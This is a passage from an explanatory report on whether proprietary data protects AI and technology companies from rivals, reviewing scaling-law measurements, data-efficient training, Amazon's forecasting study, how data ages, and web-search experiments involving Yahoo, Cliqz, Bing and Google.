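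The main model also leaves out the third link in the data-moat claim, whether a rival can get an equivalent elsewhere, because its firms learn only by selling. In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright discuss what happens when firms can learn in other ways. A rival can copy a visible improvement, such as a better screen layout, without the data that inspired it, but a less visible one, such as a better way to assign call-centre staff, is harder to copy. The Tokyo startup VAAK trained software to spot shoplifters on 100,000 hours of shop footage, but Hagiu and Wright point out that other startups could get similar footage fairly easily.

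A large dataset may also lack the relevant data. The startup x.ai built an assistant that arranged meetings by email, and its founder, Dennis Mortensen, wasn't worried about Google's enormous stores of emails and calendars because they contained no negotiations between a software agent and a human. He said of Google, "They actually have no data set, as in zero." A model with a single N for each firm can't capture this because it treats one period of sales as one unit of relevant experience, whatever the data contains.

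The hardest quantity to estimate is f, because it measures value to customers, while engineers measure accuracy, and the two curves can have completely different shapes. Hagiu and Wright's example is Mobileye, which makes collision-warning systems for cars. Its accuracy probably rose quickly to 90% and then improved slowly over many more test miles. Drivers may get most of the value from the last few percentage points, since a system that misses one hazard in ten is of little use. Mobileye's lead may therefore be harder to close than the early flattening of its accuracy curve suggests. For a television that recommends programmes, even perfect accuracy might be worth almost nothing to someone who mainly wants a bigger screen.

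Measuring f inside one company doesn't fully settle whether data protects a leader. Aridor and colleagues object to studies that infer a weak feedback loop from diminishing returns to data, because those studies hold the supply of data fixed. Under competition, a small difference in quality changes which firm gets the next user, and a better algorithm also gathers more informative data from each user. When users can switch for free, these effects can still decide which firm wins the market, even if the measured returns to data look flat.

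## Measurements of what more data buys

The economic models above take the learning curve as given. To measure one, researchers train the same kind of model several times on growing amounts of data and record the error each time. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, did this at the Chinese technology company Baidu for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They shuffled each dataset so that a small sample would resemble the whole, then took samples that roughly doubled in size. They searched for the best model size for each sample, because a model that is too small stops improving however much data it gets. One small speech model, for example, stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio. They scored every model on the same test examples, none of which were used in training.

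### The shape of the curve

With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues' image models needed about 25 pictures per category before they learned anything useful. After that, the error follows a power law:

error = a × n^(−b) + c

Here n is the amount of data, a sets the scale, and the exponent b determines how fast the error falls as n grows. The floor, c, is the error that would remain with unlimited data, because some inputs are ambiguous and some labels are wrong. More data can reduce only the first term, the removable error.

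A company with ten times its rival's data multiplies its removable error by 10^(−b). If b is 0.3, that halves it. If b is 0.1, the removable error falls by only about a fifth. The exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured imply the following:

| Task | Exponent | Fall in removable error with ten times the data | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 0.31 | 51% | 9 times as much |
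| Speech recognition | 0.30 | 50% | 10 times |
| Translation | 0.13 | 26% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 14% | 39,000 times |

Epoch AI's *Scaling Laws Literature Review* notes that measured exponents are usually below 1/2. Statistical theory had often predicted an exponent of 1/2 or 1.

The floor makes a data lead less visible to customers. Suppose a follower has an error rate of 9%, of which 5 points are the floor. With b at 0.3, a leader with ten times the data gets to 7%. The leader has halved the removable error, but its customers see only two fewer mistakes per hundred predictions.

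Better methods lowered Hestness and colleagues' error curves without making them steeper. For next-character prediction, a different training algorithm cut the error by about 5%. Because that curve is so flat, a company would need about 1.7 times as much data to get the same improvement. When the curve is flat, a competitor will therefore find it hard to collect as much data as the leader, but a modest improvement in method can make up for a large shortage.

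### Training when data runs short

Later research on language models added model size to the formula. The best-known version, Chinchilla (2022), gives the error as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Developers used it to decide how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more text. But *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that the formula treats a repeated token like a new one. A company with a fixed private archive has to repeat its text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) that repetition beyond a certain point makes the model worse.

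Recent work has concentrated on getting more from a fixed body of text, because compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by 3% a year, while the compute spent on pretraining quadruples. They trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. Under the usual recipe, models began to memorise the text after too many passes and got worse at predicting other text. Kim and colleagues fixed this by penalising large parameters up to 30 times more strongly than normal. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped further, because each model had learned different patterns. They estimate that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well, even with unlimited compute.

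They also tested the method on a model that had finished its general training and needed to learn mathematics, which is closer to what an application startup does. Their method did better with 4 billion tokens of mathematical text than ordinary training did with 73 billion, so the follower won with about a twentieth of the data.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), at the research company Q Labs, went further in *q0*. They saved many versions of a model during a long training run, trained each new version partly on the predictions of the one before, and combined the versions using weights fitted on separate text. With 100 million tokens and 960 passes over them, the combination did as well as a standard recipe would with about 12.9 times the text. Most of that gain came from simple averaging, which had already reached about 10 times. Baron, Berman and colleagues (October 2026), in *Improving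 Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, reported a 14% fall in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, on the same amount of text.

These experiments are tiny compared with the training of a frontier model, and Kim and colleagues are extrapolating when they predict that their gains will persist at larger scales. But the small scale may be the relevant one for a startup, since 100 million tokens is roughly 75 million words, a plausible size for one company's archive of contracts or support tickets.

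The methods are public, so a leader can use them too. If both companies get five times as much out of their data, the leader still has ten times as much effective data as the follower. The absolute gap in error shrinks, though. With b at 0.3, removable errors of 4% and 2% fall to about 2.47% and 1.23%, so a two-point lead becomes about 1.2 points. A follower who adopts the methods first gains much more, but needs the compute for hundreds of passes over the text and often for running several models at once. Kim and colleagues reduced the compute needed to run the models by distilling eight into one, which kept 83% of the benefit of averaging them.

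### How little data adaptation takes

Most application startups build on a foundation model, so even before they have customers, they have much of the performance that training data can provide. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) measured how much was left to learn on 30 tasks from fields such as law, medicine, finance and customer service. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, on between 50 and 5,000 examples of each task and compared its accuracy with human performance.

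The effect of adding examples varied widely across the 30 tasks. On some, accuracy jumped after 50 examples, while on others it barely changed until the model had seen far more, then rose sharply. The gains mostly levelled off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples. Even if a lawyer charges $50 to label each example, 5,000 labels cost $250,000, which a funded competitor could afford.

The choice of tasks probably makes data look less valuable than it is. Je and Raffel wanted tasks with a known human score and performance that levelled off within their budget, and most of their tasks were classification or multiple choice. On two broad tests of knowledge, one covering 21 medical subjects, the model stayed below about 75% of the human level even after 10,000 examples. Fine-tuning seems to teach a narrow skill faster than a large body of facts.

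A founder can find out whether a product's task needs a large dataset without labelling much data. Je and Raffel take 32 labelled examples from those the model is least sure about and calculate how each would change the model's parameters. If the changes point in similar directions, learning from one example also helps the model with the others, and a small dataset is enough. Their predictions of a task's data efficiency were off by 8.6% on average, so an investor who hears that a startup's 100,000 records are essential could ask for this test.

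Reinforcement learning may need even less data. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which training on as few as one or four problems improved a language model.

A small dataset can also fail to help. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) describes an attempt to adapt a hospital's ultrasound model to a cheap handheld probe. Without adaptation, the model's measurements differed from the hospital's records by 17.06 mm on average. Fine-tuning on two images increased the error. From four images upward the error fell steadily, but no training set gave a statistically significant improvement on the original model. Part of the problem was the labels, hand-drawn outlines that themselves differed from the hospital's records by 10.44 mm. A model that copied the outlines perfectly could have reduced the error by only about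 6.6 mm, and the best one achieved a fifth of that. The experiment had only 18 test patients and could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, it illustrates how bad labels raise the minimum achievable error, which more images with the same kind of outline would not have lowered.

### Amazon's sales forecasts

Laboratory curves don't show whether more data helps a working business. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, studied five years of Amazon's weekly sales forecasts for 36 product lines. Amazon uses these forecasts to order stock, so a bad one leaves it with empty shelves or unsold goods.

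Amazon's data can grow by adding more weeks of sales for each product (T) or more products in the same category (N). Bajari and colleagues' theoretical model predicts that the gap between the forecast error and its floor shrinks in proportion to 1/√T + 1/√N. Because the two terms are added, a large N can't make up for a small T. To test this, they set an error threshold for each product line that 30% of its forecasts would exceed, and counted any error above it as a "big error". They estimated how the chance of a big error changed with T and N, comparing each product with itself over time.

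Longer histories made Amazon's forecasts more accurate. In electronics, with 6,079 products and about 497,000 weekly observations, a product with more than 199 weeks of history was 34 percentage points less likely to have a large forecast error than it had been in its first 20 weeks. However, Amazon was also improving its methods over those years. When Bajari and colleagues controlled for changes that affected all products in a given week, the benefit fell to about 5 points. The true effect of longer histories probably lies between these estimates, because the first includes gains from better methods and the second excludes some gains from longer histories.

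Adding more products hardly improved forecast accuracy. In electronics, the larger categories had no fewer big errors, and in some versions of the analysis they had slightly more. In a few lines, such as shoes and kitchen goods, accuracy improved as a category grew from very small, then stopped improving. The forecasting team told Bajari and colleagues that it didn't train on all the data and often regarded the growing range of products as an engineering problem.

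Forecasts also improved for reasons unrelated to T and N. With both held constant, the chance of a big error in electronics fell by about 32 percentage points over four and a half years in the version with a smooth trend. Bajari and colleagues attribute this to better models and computing equipment, though a changing mix of products may explain part of the improvement, since products that never sell are easy to forecast.

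A retailer with a few thousand products could therefore forecast about as well as Amazon if its products had equally long histories. Neither company can build those histories any faster. In many product lines, half or more of the products enter or leave in a given year, so Amazon also keeps having to forecast new products with no history. The study is less informative about a startup with fifty products, because the number of products did sometimes matter in small categories. Bajari was also Amazon's chief economist, and the company had an interest in the answer at a time when regulators were worried about feedback loops in data. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis because the data is private.

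Forecasting has since become easier for newcomers. Chronos-2, a model pretrained on many time series, forecasts a new series from its past values without further training. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports that it beat statistical methods and purpose-trained neural networks on a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks. An earlier paper on the model, *Chronos-2* (2025), found that versions trained only on synthetic data did only slightly worse than versions that also used real data. A rival without Amazon's records can thus start with a good forecaster. Longer histories still help, since *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes that they give such models more information to work with.

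### A chatbot that stopped learning

The customer-support chatbot in Casado and Lauten's essay is a more extreme case of diminishing returns. Arun Chaganty of the startup Eloquent Labs measured the share of customer "intents" (the things people want when they write in) covered by a growing collection of questions. The first 20% of the effort covered about 20% of intents. Coverage then rose more slowly and levelled off near 40%, because customers asked many of the remaining questions only once. At that point, collecting more questions couldn't extend the leader's advantage, and a competitor could catch up completely.

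This is a single curve from one company, published in 2019 without the underlying data. The 40% limit also depended on the technology. A current language model can usually interpret an oddly worded complaint about a parcel even if that wording wasn't in its training data, so the limit is probably much higher today. That improvement came from foundation models that every competitor can use, so it would have given little advantage to the company that had spent years collecting questions.

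### How data ages

So far, every record has counted equally toward n, whatever its age. In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) measured how useful old records are. They trained small language models on Reddit posts from one period, tested them on posts from a later one, and worked out how much text from the later period would have produced the same error. After seven years, 100 megabytes of text was as useful as about 50 megabytes of current text.

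Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021), in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, repeated the measurement for separate topics:

| Topic | Years until the data loses half its value |
|---|---|
| World news | 3.0 |
| Basketball (NBA) | 3.7 |
| Politics | 4.6 |
| American football (NFL) | 6.9 |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 |
| Technology | 12.8 |
| Relationships | 66.7 |
| History | 168.9 |

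The posts covered only 2006 to 2018, so the longest figures are extrapolations that indicate little more than a very slow decline. The decline isn't always smooth. Political text from 2012 lost most of its value around 2015, as the American presidential campaign changed what people argued about.

To see what ageing does to a lead, suppose that data loses half its value each year and that a leader collects the same amount every year. After five years, its data is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 1.94 years of fresh data. However long it continues, it will never reach 2. An entrant that collects data at the same rate has 1.0 after one year and 1.5 after two. The table shows how much higher the entrant's removable error is than the leader's, with an exponent of 0.3, if it enters when the leader has five years of data:

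| Years since entry | Leader's data, in fresh years | Entrant's data, in fresh years | Entrant's extra removable error | The same if data never aged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 | 1.0 | 23% | 71% |
| 2 | 1.98 | 1.5 | 9% | 46% |
| 3 | 1.99 | 1.75 | 4% | 34% |

A half-life of one year is shorter than any in the Reddit data. At the three-year half-life of world news, the leader's five years of data are still worth only 3.3 years of fresh data.

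The entrant catches up here only because it collects data as fast as the leader. If the leader has ten times as many customers and so collects data ten times as fast, its data advantage never falls below tenfold, and the entrant's removable error stays at least twice as high. As data ages, the leader loses the advantage of having started early but keeps the advantage of being bigger. Valavi and colleagues therefore advise companies in fast-changing fields to focus more on increasing the flow of new data than on keeping old data, and they warn regulators that the need for a large user base could concentrate such markets.

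Adding up discounted years is also a simplification. Valavi and colleagues prove that even an unlimited amount of old data is worth only a limited amount of current data. A model that had learned the language of 2012 perfectly would still make mistakes on today's text, and a rival with enough recent text would make fewer. They also show that old data can make a model worse by outweighing newer data, in which case the leader would do better to delete some of its archive.

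### When extra data keeps paying

Extra data stays valuable for longer when rare cases matter. If a fault appears in one in 10,000 machine records, a company with 10,000 records has a 37% chance of never having seen it, while a company with 100,000 has probably seen it about ten times. If the smaller company's model always misses the fault and the larger company's always catches it, their overall accuracy differs by only a hundredth of a percentage point. That difference is too small to notice on a learning curve, but it matters to a customer whose turbine breaks. Rare search queries raise the same issue on a far larger scale.

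The value of a more accurate model also depends on how much each mistake costs. A product that makes a million decisions a year and cuts its error rate from 2% to 1% avoids 10,000 mistakes a year. If each mistake is a bad word suggestion, and the user's annoyance is valued at ten cents, the improvement is worth $1,000 a year. If each is a wrongly rejected insurance claim that costs $500 to correct, it is worth $5 million. Even with the same learning curve, only the second company has much reason to keep buying data after the curve flattens.

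New data also stays valuable when conditions change, as Ng argued, but a company in a fast-changing field may be spending heavily on data just to maintain its position.

An accuracy curve doesn't show what customers would pay for greater accuracy, and its slope depends on how researchers count mistakes. Hestness and colleagues scored their image models in two ways. With ten times the data, the error halved when the model's first guess had to be right (an exponent of 0.31) and fell by two thirds when any of five guesses could be right (an exponent of 0.49). A doctor reading a scan might care about the first measure, and a shopper looking through five suggested products might care about the second. Bajari and colleagues' measure has a similar weakness because it treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike, although running out of stock and having unsold stock cost Amazon different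 amounts.

Large gains in data efficiency can also make very little difference to users. In Mandal and colleagues' experiment, switching from simple averaging to their full method helped about as much as having 30% more text, judging by three question-answering tests, but the average score on those tests rose only from 64.4% to 66.0%. To find out whether anyone would pay for the difference, a company would have to give some customers the worse version and see how many left.

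## Experiments in web search

Researchers have come closest to running that test in web search, where they have given some users worse results and tracked whether those users left.

Search is easy to study because every search produces feedback. In an example from *ORCAS* (2020), someone who types "panda" may want the animal, a film, a song or a restaurant, and the pages that people click show which meaning is most popular. *ORCAS* describes a public collection of such clicks. Few others exist, because queries contain private information and because the engine with the most traffic would help its competitors by sharing its data.

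Google handles about 90% of the world's searches, so it collects far more clicks than anyone else. He, Kannan and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, write that a well-funded newcomer could overtake the leader if algorithms mostly determine the quality of results. If past searches matter more, they write, a newcomer could do much worse for lack of data, even with a better algorithm.

Even in the second case, data protects Google only if people choose a search engine for the quality of its results. Researchers have mostly measured either the effect of data on quality or the effect of quality on demand, but not both together.

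### What search logs reveal

In *Data Network Effects*, Schaefer and Sapi (2019) studied 32 days of Yahoo's search logs from the summer of 2010. They later published a version of this work as *Complementarities in learning from data*. The logs covered about 80 million searches by 29 million users for 67,000 different keywords. Schaefer and Sapi counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top unpaid result. If the user clicked that result, then came back and chose a lower one, they counted the search as a failure.

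Results for a keyword improved as more people searched for it, and improved faster when Yahoo had longer histories of those people. If Yahoo knows that one "panda" searcher reads about zoos and another about films, it can use each click to help similar people later. Within-user learning therefore speeds up across-user learning. Hagiu and Wright identified this combination as a possible source of a true network effect, and Schaefer and Sapi's findings suggest that the combination exists in search. However, the logs don't show whether anyone chose Yahoo because of its better results, and people with long histories may also search for things that are easier to find.

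Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, found no benefit to search quality from keeping long search histories. Under pressure from European regulators, Yahoo cut the time it kept search records from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Bing cut its time from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. Yahoo raised its limit to 18 months in April 2011. Chiou and Tucker used traffic data on British users to measure how often people left a search engine for another search page, a sign that the first search had failed. They compared the engine that had changed its policy with those that hadn't.

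None of the three changes had a statistically significant effect. The average search page received 0.85% of the clicks leaving an engine. Over the shortest window of two months, this figure fell by 0.05 percentage points after Bing's cut and by 0.01 after Yahoo's, and rose by 0.01 after Yahoo's extension. The two-month estimate for Bing is fairly precise, but the Yahoo estimates are not. The estimate for Yahoo's cut is compatible with a rise of about 0.22 points, or a quarter of the average.

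The policies also removed much less data than the change in retention periods suggests. The companies mostly anonymised old records, for example by deleting the internet addresses attached to them. They could still use old clicks to learn that most people who type "panda" want the animal. Chiou and Tucker therefore tested the value of old personal histories at companies that kept several months of newer ones. Yahoo apparently thought the old histories had some value, since it said it returned to 18 months because it needed more data to personalise its services.

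Both pairs of researchers have ties to interested parties. Tucker has received money from Google for other research, and Sapi works for the European Commission's competition department, which has fined Google.

### Varying a small engine's data

Search logs can overstate how much data improves results, because popular queries may be easier to answer. Almost any engine can find Facebook for someone who types "facebook", even if few people have typed it before. He and colleagues wrote that the ideal experiment would hold a query's difficulty fixed and vary how much data the engine has about past searches.

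Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, ran that experiment in April 2020 with Cliqz, a small privacy-focused search engine in Munich. Cliqz collected a week of queries from German users of its browser software, whichever search engine they had used, and sorted the queries by frequency:

| Queries | Average searches per week for each query | Share of all searches |
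|---|---|---|
| Most popular 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Remaining 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

Klein and colleagues call the last two groups rare queries. Together they made up 74% of searches.

The researchers drew 1,000 queries from each group. Cliqz produced results for them with the same algorithm and index of web pages, but with twelve different amounts of click data, from 0.1% to all of what it had. Two research assistants and several hundred online workers rated the top five results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale. They also rated results from Google and Bing, without knowing which engine had produced which list.

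For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and were then about as good as Google's. For rare queries, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all of its data. Google's own results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones, so rare queries accounted for the overall gap in quality. Klein and colleagues found the same pattern when they ignored the ratings and counted how many of Cliqz's top five results also appeared in Google's.

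This is good evidence that more data improves results for rare queries, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between Cliqz and Google more data would close. Cliqz never had Google's data, and Google's algorithm may also be better at rare queries. Klein and colleagues think they underestimated the effect of data, partly because Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets. Retraining would probably have made the algorithm worse.

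However, their method of shrinking the data may have exaggerated the effect for rare queries. To simulate having 90% of the data, they multiplied each page's click count by 0.9 and rounded down. A page with one click for a query was left with none, whereas randomly removing a tenth of the data would have kept that click nine times out of ten. Pages with only one click are presumably common for rare queries, so some of the improvement between 90% and 100% of the data may come from rounding.

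The 74% figure also depends on the size of the sample, since a query that Cliqz saw once in a week may reach Google thousands of times. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, examined a year of Bing's logs and found that 38.7% of searches were for queries made fewer than 100 times. Rare queries are a large part of search by either measure.

Klein and colleagues conclude that data sharing by large engines is necessary for more competition, though probably not sufficient. Their experiment doesn't establish that sharing is necessary, because it held one 2020 algorithm fixed and so can't rule out that a better one, such as a current language model, would make up for missing clicks. Jens Prüfer, a co-author, had already proposed mandatory data sharing and helped build the model described earlier in which search markets tip towards one firm.

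Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing. Matching Google on popular queries evidently wasn't enough to save the company, but the experiment couldn't show whether better results for rare queries would have saved it.

### Removing a leader's suggestions

A company that trails the market leader can also pay to use what the leader has learned. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, measured what happens when a company stops doing so. They worked with a large Chinese technology company whose app combines a search engine with news, video and books. When a user starts typing, the app suggests about ten complete searches. The company generated some of these suggestions itself and paid China's leading search engine for others.

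Between May 17 and September 1, 2021, the company withheld the leader's suggestions from a random half of about 2.39 million users, while keeping the ranking algorithm and the screen the same for everyone. Users without the leader's suggestions clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often than the others. They also pressed the search button 5.7% more often, apparently because they were typing out their own searches.

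The worse suggestions had a smaller effect on clicks on search results. Lei and colleagues estimate that a 10% fall in clicks on suggestions reduces clicks on the top search result by 1.85%, so the 4.6% fall in clicks on suggestions implies that clicks on the top result fell by less than 1%. The number of searches didn't change significantly in any week.

The loss also shrank by about half over the experiment, from 8.1% to 9% fewer clicks on suggestions in the first three weeks to 3.6% to 4.5% fewer in the last few. Lei and colleagues think the company was learning from its own data. Without the leader's suggestions on the list, people clicked on more of the company's own, and those clicks helped improve its predictions. The company couldn't easily train on the leader's suggestions, because it received only the finished text and not the information behind it.

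Two findings support this explanation. The loss was smaller for queries that the same user had entered before and for queries that other users had entered often. New users showed the same decline over time as returning ones, which makes it unlikely that people just got used to worse suggestions. Lei and colleagues still call their evidence about the cause only suggestive.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the leader's data from that of its algorithm, since the suggestions depended on both. Though a follower, the company had about 100 million monthly users of its search suggestions, so it could replace the missing data much faster than a startup could. Its users also had other reasons to keep opening the app, so a stand-alone search engine with worse suggestions might have lost more users.

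### Paying Google users to try Bing

Allcott and colleagues tested demand directly. In the spring of 2024 they recruited Americans who searched on a desktop or laptop computer, and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches for two months. Of the 1,461 people who kept the extension to the end, 96% normally used Google. The researchers assigned these Google users at random to several groups:

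| What the researchers did | What Google users did |
|---|---|
| Asked them to choose a default search engine | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 58% switched, and 33% of those then chose to stay |
| Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted, and Bing's share among them was still 46% after two months |

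Asking people to choose a search engine removes the effort of switching and ensures that they consider it. Hardly anyone switched when asked, so most Google users at least believe that they prefer Google. But a third of those who tried Bing for two weeks changed their minds. Their ratings of its quality also rose, which means they had underestimated it.

Inattention helps explain why people in the group whose default changed kept using Bing. When the researchers asked them why, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they preferred it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their default. For everyone else, they put the cost of switching at less than a cent, so mainly their beliefs about Bing hold them back.

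Strength of preference varied widely. Offering people $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31%, which means many people were nearly indifferent. But offering $25 raised it only to 74%, and the rest apparently either strongly preferred Google or didn't want the bother of switching.

For half of the people with the $10 two-week offer, the researchers also made Bing worse by having the extension secretly reverse the order of the unpaid results on each page. Clicks on the top result fell by 15.3 percentage points, from about 24%, and people rated Bing lower. But Bing's share afterwards fell by 3.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the true effect could be as large as 9 points. Before they tried Bing, Google users had expected its results to be almost as bad as the reversed ones.

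Reversing the order of search results may not be a good way to simulate a lack of data. The right link is still on the page, and a patient user can scroll down to it, whereas an engine that has never seen a rare query may not find the right link at all. People might also put up with bad results for two weeks but not for a year. Demand may respond more to a real shortage of data than it did to the reversed results.

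### The learning curve in Bing's logs

To estimate how more data would affect Bing, Allcott and colleagues followed 43,991 queries that had not appeared in its logs for a year. Over the following year, they recorded every search for each query and how often people clicked the top result.

The researchers couldn't just compare early clicks with later ones, because people who search for a news story on its first day differ from those who look it up a month later. They therefore counted only the changes in clicks that they could predict from a change in the top-ranked page. This works if data about a query affects clicks only through the results Bing shows, which seems reasonable but is a strong assumption. They call this part of their work more speculative than the experiment.

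Allcott and colleagues' fitted curve is almost logarithmic. Each doubling of the number of searches for a query adds about half a percentage point to the share of people who click on the top result, whether the number rises from 100 to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Older studies of search logs found similar gains. By Allcott and colleagues' comparison, He and colleagues found a gain of about 2 points as a query went from 300 searches to 1,900, compared with 1.5 on the new curve. Schaefer and Sapi found a gain of 3 to 5 points between 1 search and 5,000, compared with 6.1 on the new curve.

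Allcott and colleagues estimate that the click-through rate on Bing's top result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if Bing had Google's data as well as its own.

### Why more data might not win users

The extra data would probably add less than one percentage point to Bing's market share. Reversing the results cut clicks on the top result by 15.3 points and Bing's share by 3.4 points. If the effect is proportional, a 1.3-point gain in clicks would add about 0.3 points to Bing's share, or about 0.8 points if demand responds as strongly as the experiment allows. Even that is optimistic, because the people in this part of the experiment had agreed to try Bing. Most Google users would never try it, so they wouldn't notice that it had improved.

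Allcott and colleagues' own simulation of the American desktop market gives an even smaller effect. Google's market share still rounds to 88.9% when it has to share its data with Bing. Correcting people's beliefs and removing inattention and switching costs would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%. Google would still have about three quarters of the market, because most people would still prefer it. Some of the researchers have worked for Microsoft and one has consulted for Google, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

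These results weaken the case for the feedback loop in the economic models. Aridor and colleagues assumed that every user switches at the slightest difference in reputation. In Allcott and colleagues' simulation, a third of users never reconsider their default, and the loop from users to data to quality and back to users adds only about 1% to the effect of other changes on market shares. However, Allcott and colleagues don't model how Google or Bing would change their investment in response, and Prüfer and Schottmüller expected most of the damage to come from those changes.

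Klein and colleagues' results look more favourable to data sharing, but they concern quality rather than market share, and they come from an engine much smaller than Bing. On a logarithmic curve, an engine's size matters a lot. Suppose people have searched for something 5,000 times on Google, 500 times on Bing and 5 times on a small engine. If the small engine learned at the same rate as Bing, matching Google's data would raise clicks on the top result by about 1.9 points for Bing and 5.1 points for the small engine. Shared data could therefore be worth little to the second-largest firm and a lot to a new one, though the new firm would still have to persuade people to try it.

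The two groups would also explain Bing's recent history differently. Microsoft added ChatGPT to Bing in February 2023, but Google's share had barely moved by September 2024. Klein and colleagues take this as a sign that a huge investment in algorithms can't overcome a lack of data. But the same thing would have happened if Bing had become much better and Google's users had never tried it. Few people in the experiment moved to Bing until they were paid to use it, so the second explanation seems at least as likely.

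Google's dominance is weak evidence for data moats in general, because default settings, inattention and mistaken beliefs about Bing would protect much of its share even if every engine had the same data. Data does help Google answer rare queries, and better answers probably help explain why most people prefer it.

### How far this applies to business software

Nobody has run a comparable experiment on startups that sell to businesses, so applying these results to them is inference. The link from data to quality probably carries over best. A company's questions about its own contracts or machines are mostly rare queries, and Klein and colleagues found that extra data helped most with those. But Cliqz could pool clicks from many people and learn from similar queries, whereas a startup whose clients won't let it pool their data has to learn about each client's rare cases separately.

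A click on a search result is free, instant and easy to count, but it is only a rough sign that the user found what she wanted. A lawyer who rewrites a clause in a draft contract provides much more information, but she might do it only ten times a day, and some of her changes will be matters of taste. In other businesses, feedback arrives late. An insurer, for example, may not know for a year whether a model priced a policy correctly. A startup with such scarce or slow feedback would improve its model slowly, but so would any rival that had to start without data.

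Demand for the startup's product probably depends more on quality than demand for a search engine does. A bad search result wastes a few seconds, while a mistake in a contract could cost a client millions. Business buyers also often test several products before they sign, so they should have fewer mistaken beliefs about competing products than Google's users have about Bing. If so, a lead in quality would be worth more to the startup than to a search engine.

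Switching costs are likely to be much higher for business software than for web search. A Google user can change her default search engine in a minute, but a company that replaces its software may have to move its records, retrain its staff and wait for a contract to expire. The employees who use the product usually didn't choose it, much like someone whose browser came with a default search engine. Allcott and colleagues suspect that their estimate of switching costs is too low because their participants probably didn't sign up on employer-managed computers. A startup that keeps its clients for years may therefore credit its data when the clients stay because switching is inconvenient.

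A business startup could copy the experiment's payments by offering a free pilot. At $10 per trial, with one person in three staying, each convert cost about $30, not counting what the researchers paid people to take part. Paying for trials is a small version of the entrant's strategy in Hagiu and Wright's model, but it works only if the product is better than people expect. Bing users already knew what Google was like, so those who tried it were no more likely to choose it afterwards than those who were simply asked to choose.

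Founders can run some of these tests themselves. A company needs about 17,000 searches with each version of its product to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of successful searches from 23.5% to 24.8%, at the usual 5% significance level. A startup with 500 users who each search ten times a day would have enough in a week. Detecting a rise in contract renewals from 80% to 85% takes about 900 customers in each group, so a startup with 40 clients has too few. It can test whether more data improves its product, but it will have to rely on interviews, pilots and the reasons clients give when they leave to judge the effect on sales.

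Lei and colleagues' experiment is also relevant to startups that build on another company's model. Renting the leader's suggestions immediately improved the follower's product but seems to have slowed the follower's own learning. A startup that shows its clients a supplier's answers may have the same problem unless it records what the clients do with those answers and has the right to learn from it.

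## Tests of specialised models against general ones

A startup that builds on a foundation model also competes with that model's developer, whose chatbot can attempt the same tasks, such as contract review or diagnosis. The chatbot's next version may do them better without any of the startup's data. Since 2023, researchers and companies have run many tests comparing specialised products with general models. Each type has done better in some, and the result often depends on how a company adapted its product and who chose the questions.

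### Four ways to adapt a model

The cheapest method is to put instructions and a few good worked examples in front of every question. A contract-review startup might list the clauses its clients refuse to sign and include five examples that a lawyer has marked up. The startup pays for a few days of a specialist's time, plus a small charge on each request for the extra text. The model doesn't change, so the startup can move its instructions to a better model when one appears, after checking that they still work.

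Retrieval requires a collection of documents and software that finds the right passages. The startup pays to clean and index the documents, keep them current, and have the model read the search results. This work remains useful when the startup changes models, and a better model can usually do more with the same documents.

Fine-tuning requires examples of questions with good answers, but Je and Raffel found that a few thousand are often enough. Continued pretraining instead trains the model on a large body of text from one field, without question-and-answer pairs. Both methods change the model's parameters, and those changes don't carry over to a new model. A startup that switches models keeps its examples but has to repeat the training. The new model may already do what the examples were meant to teach.

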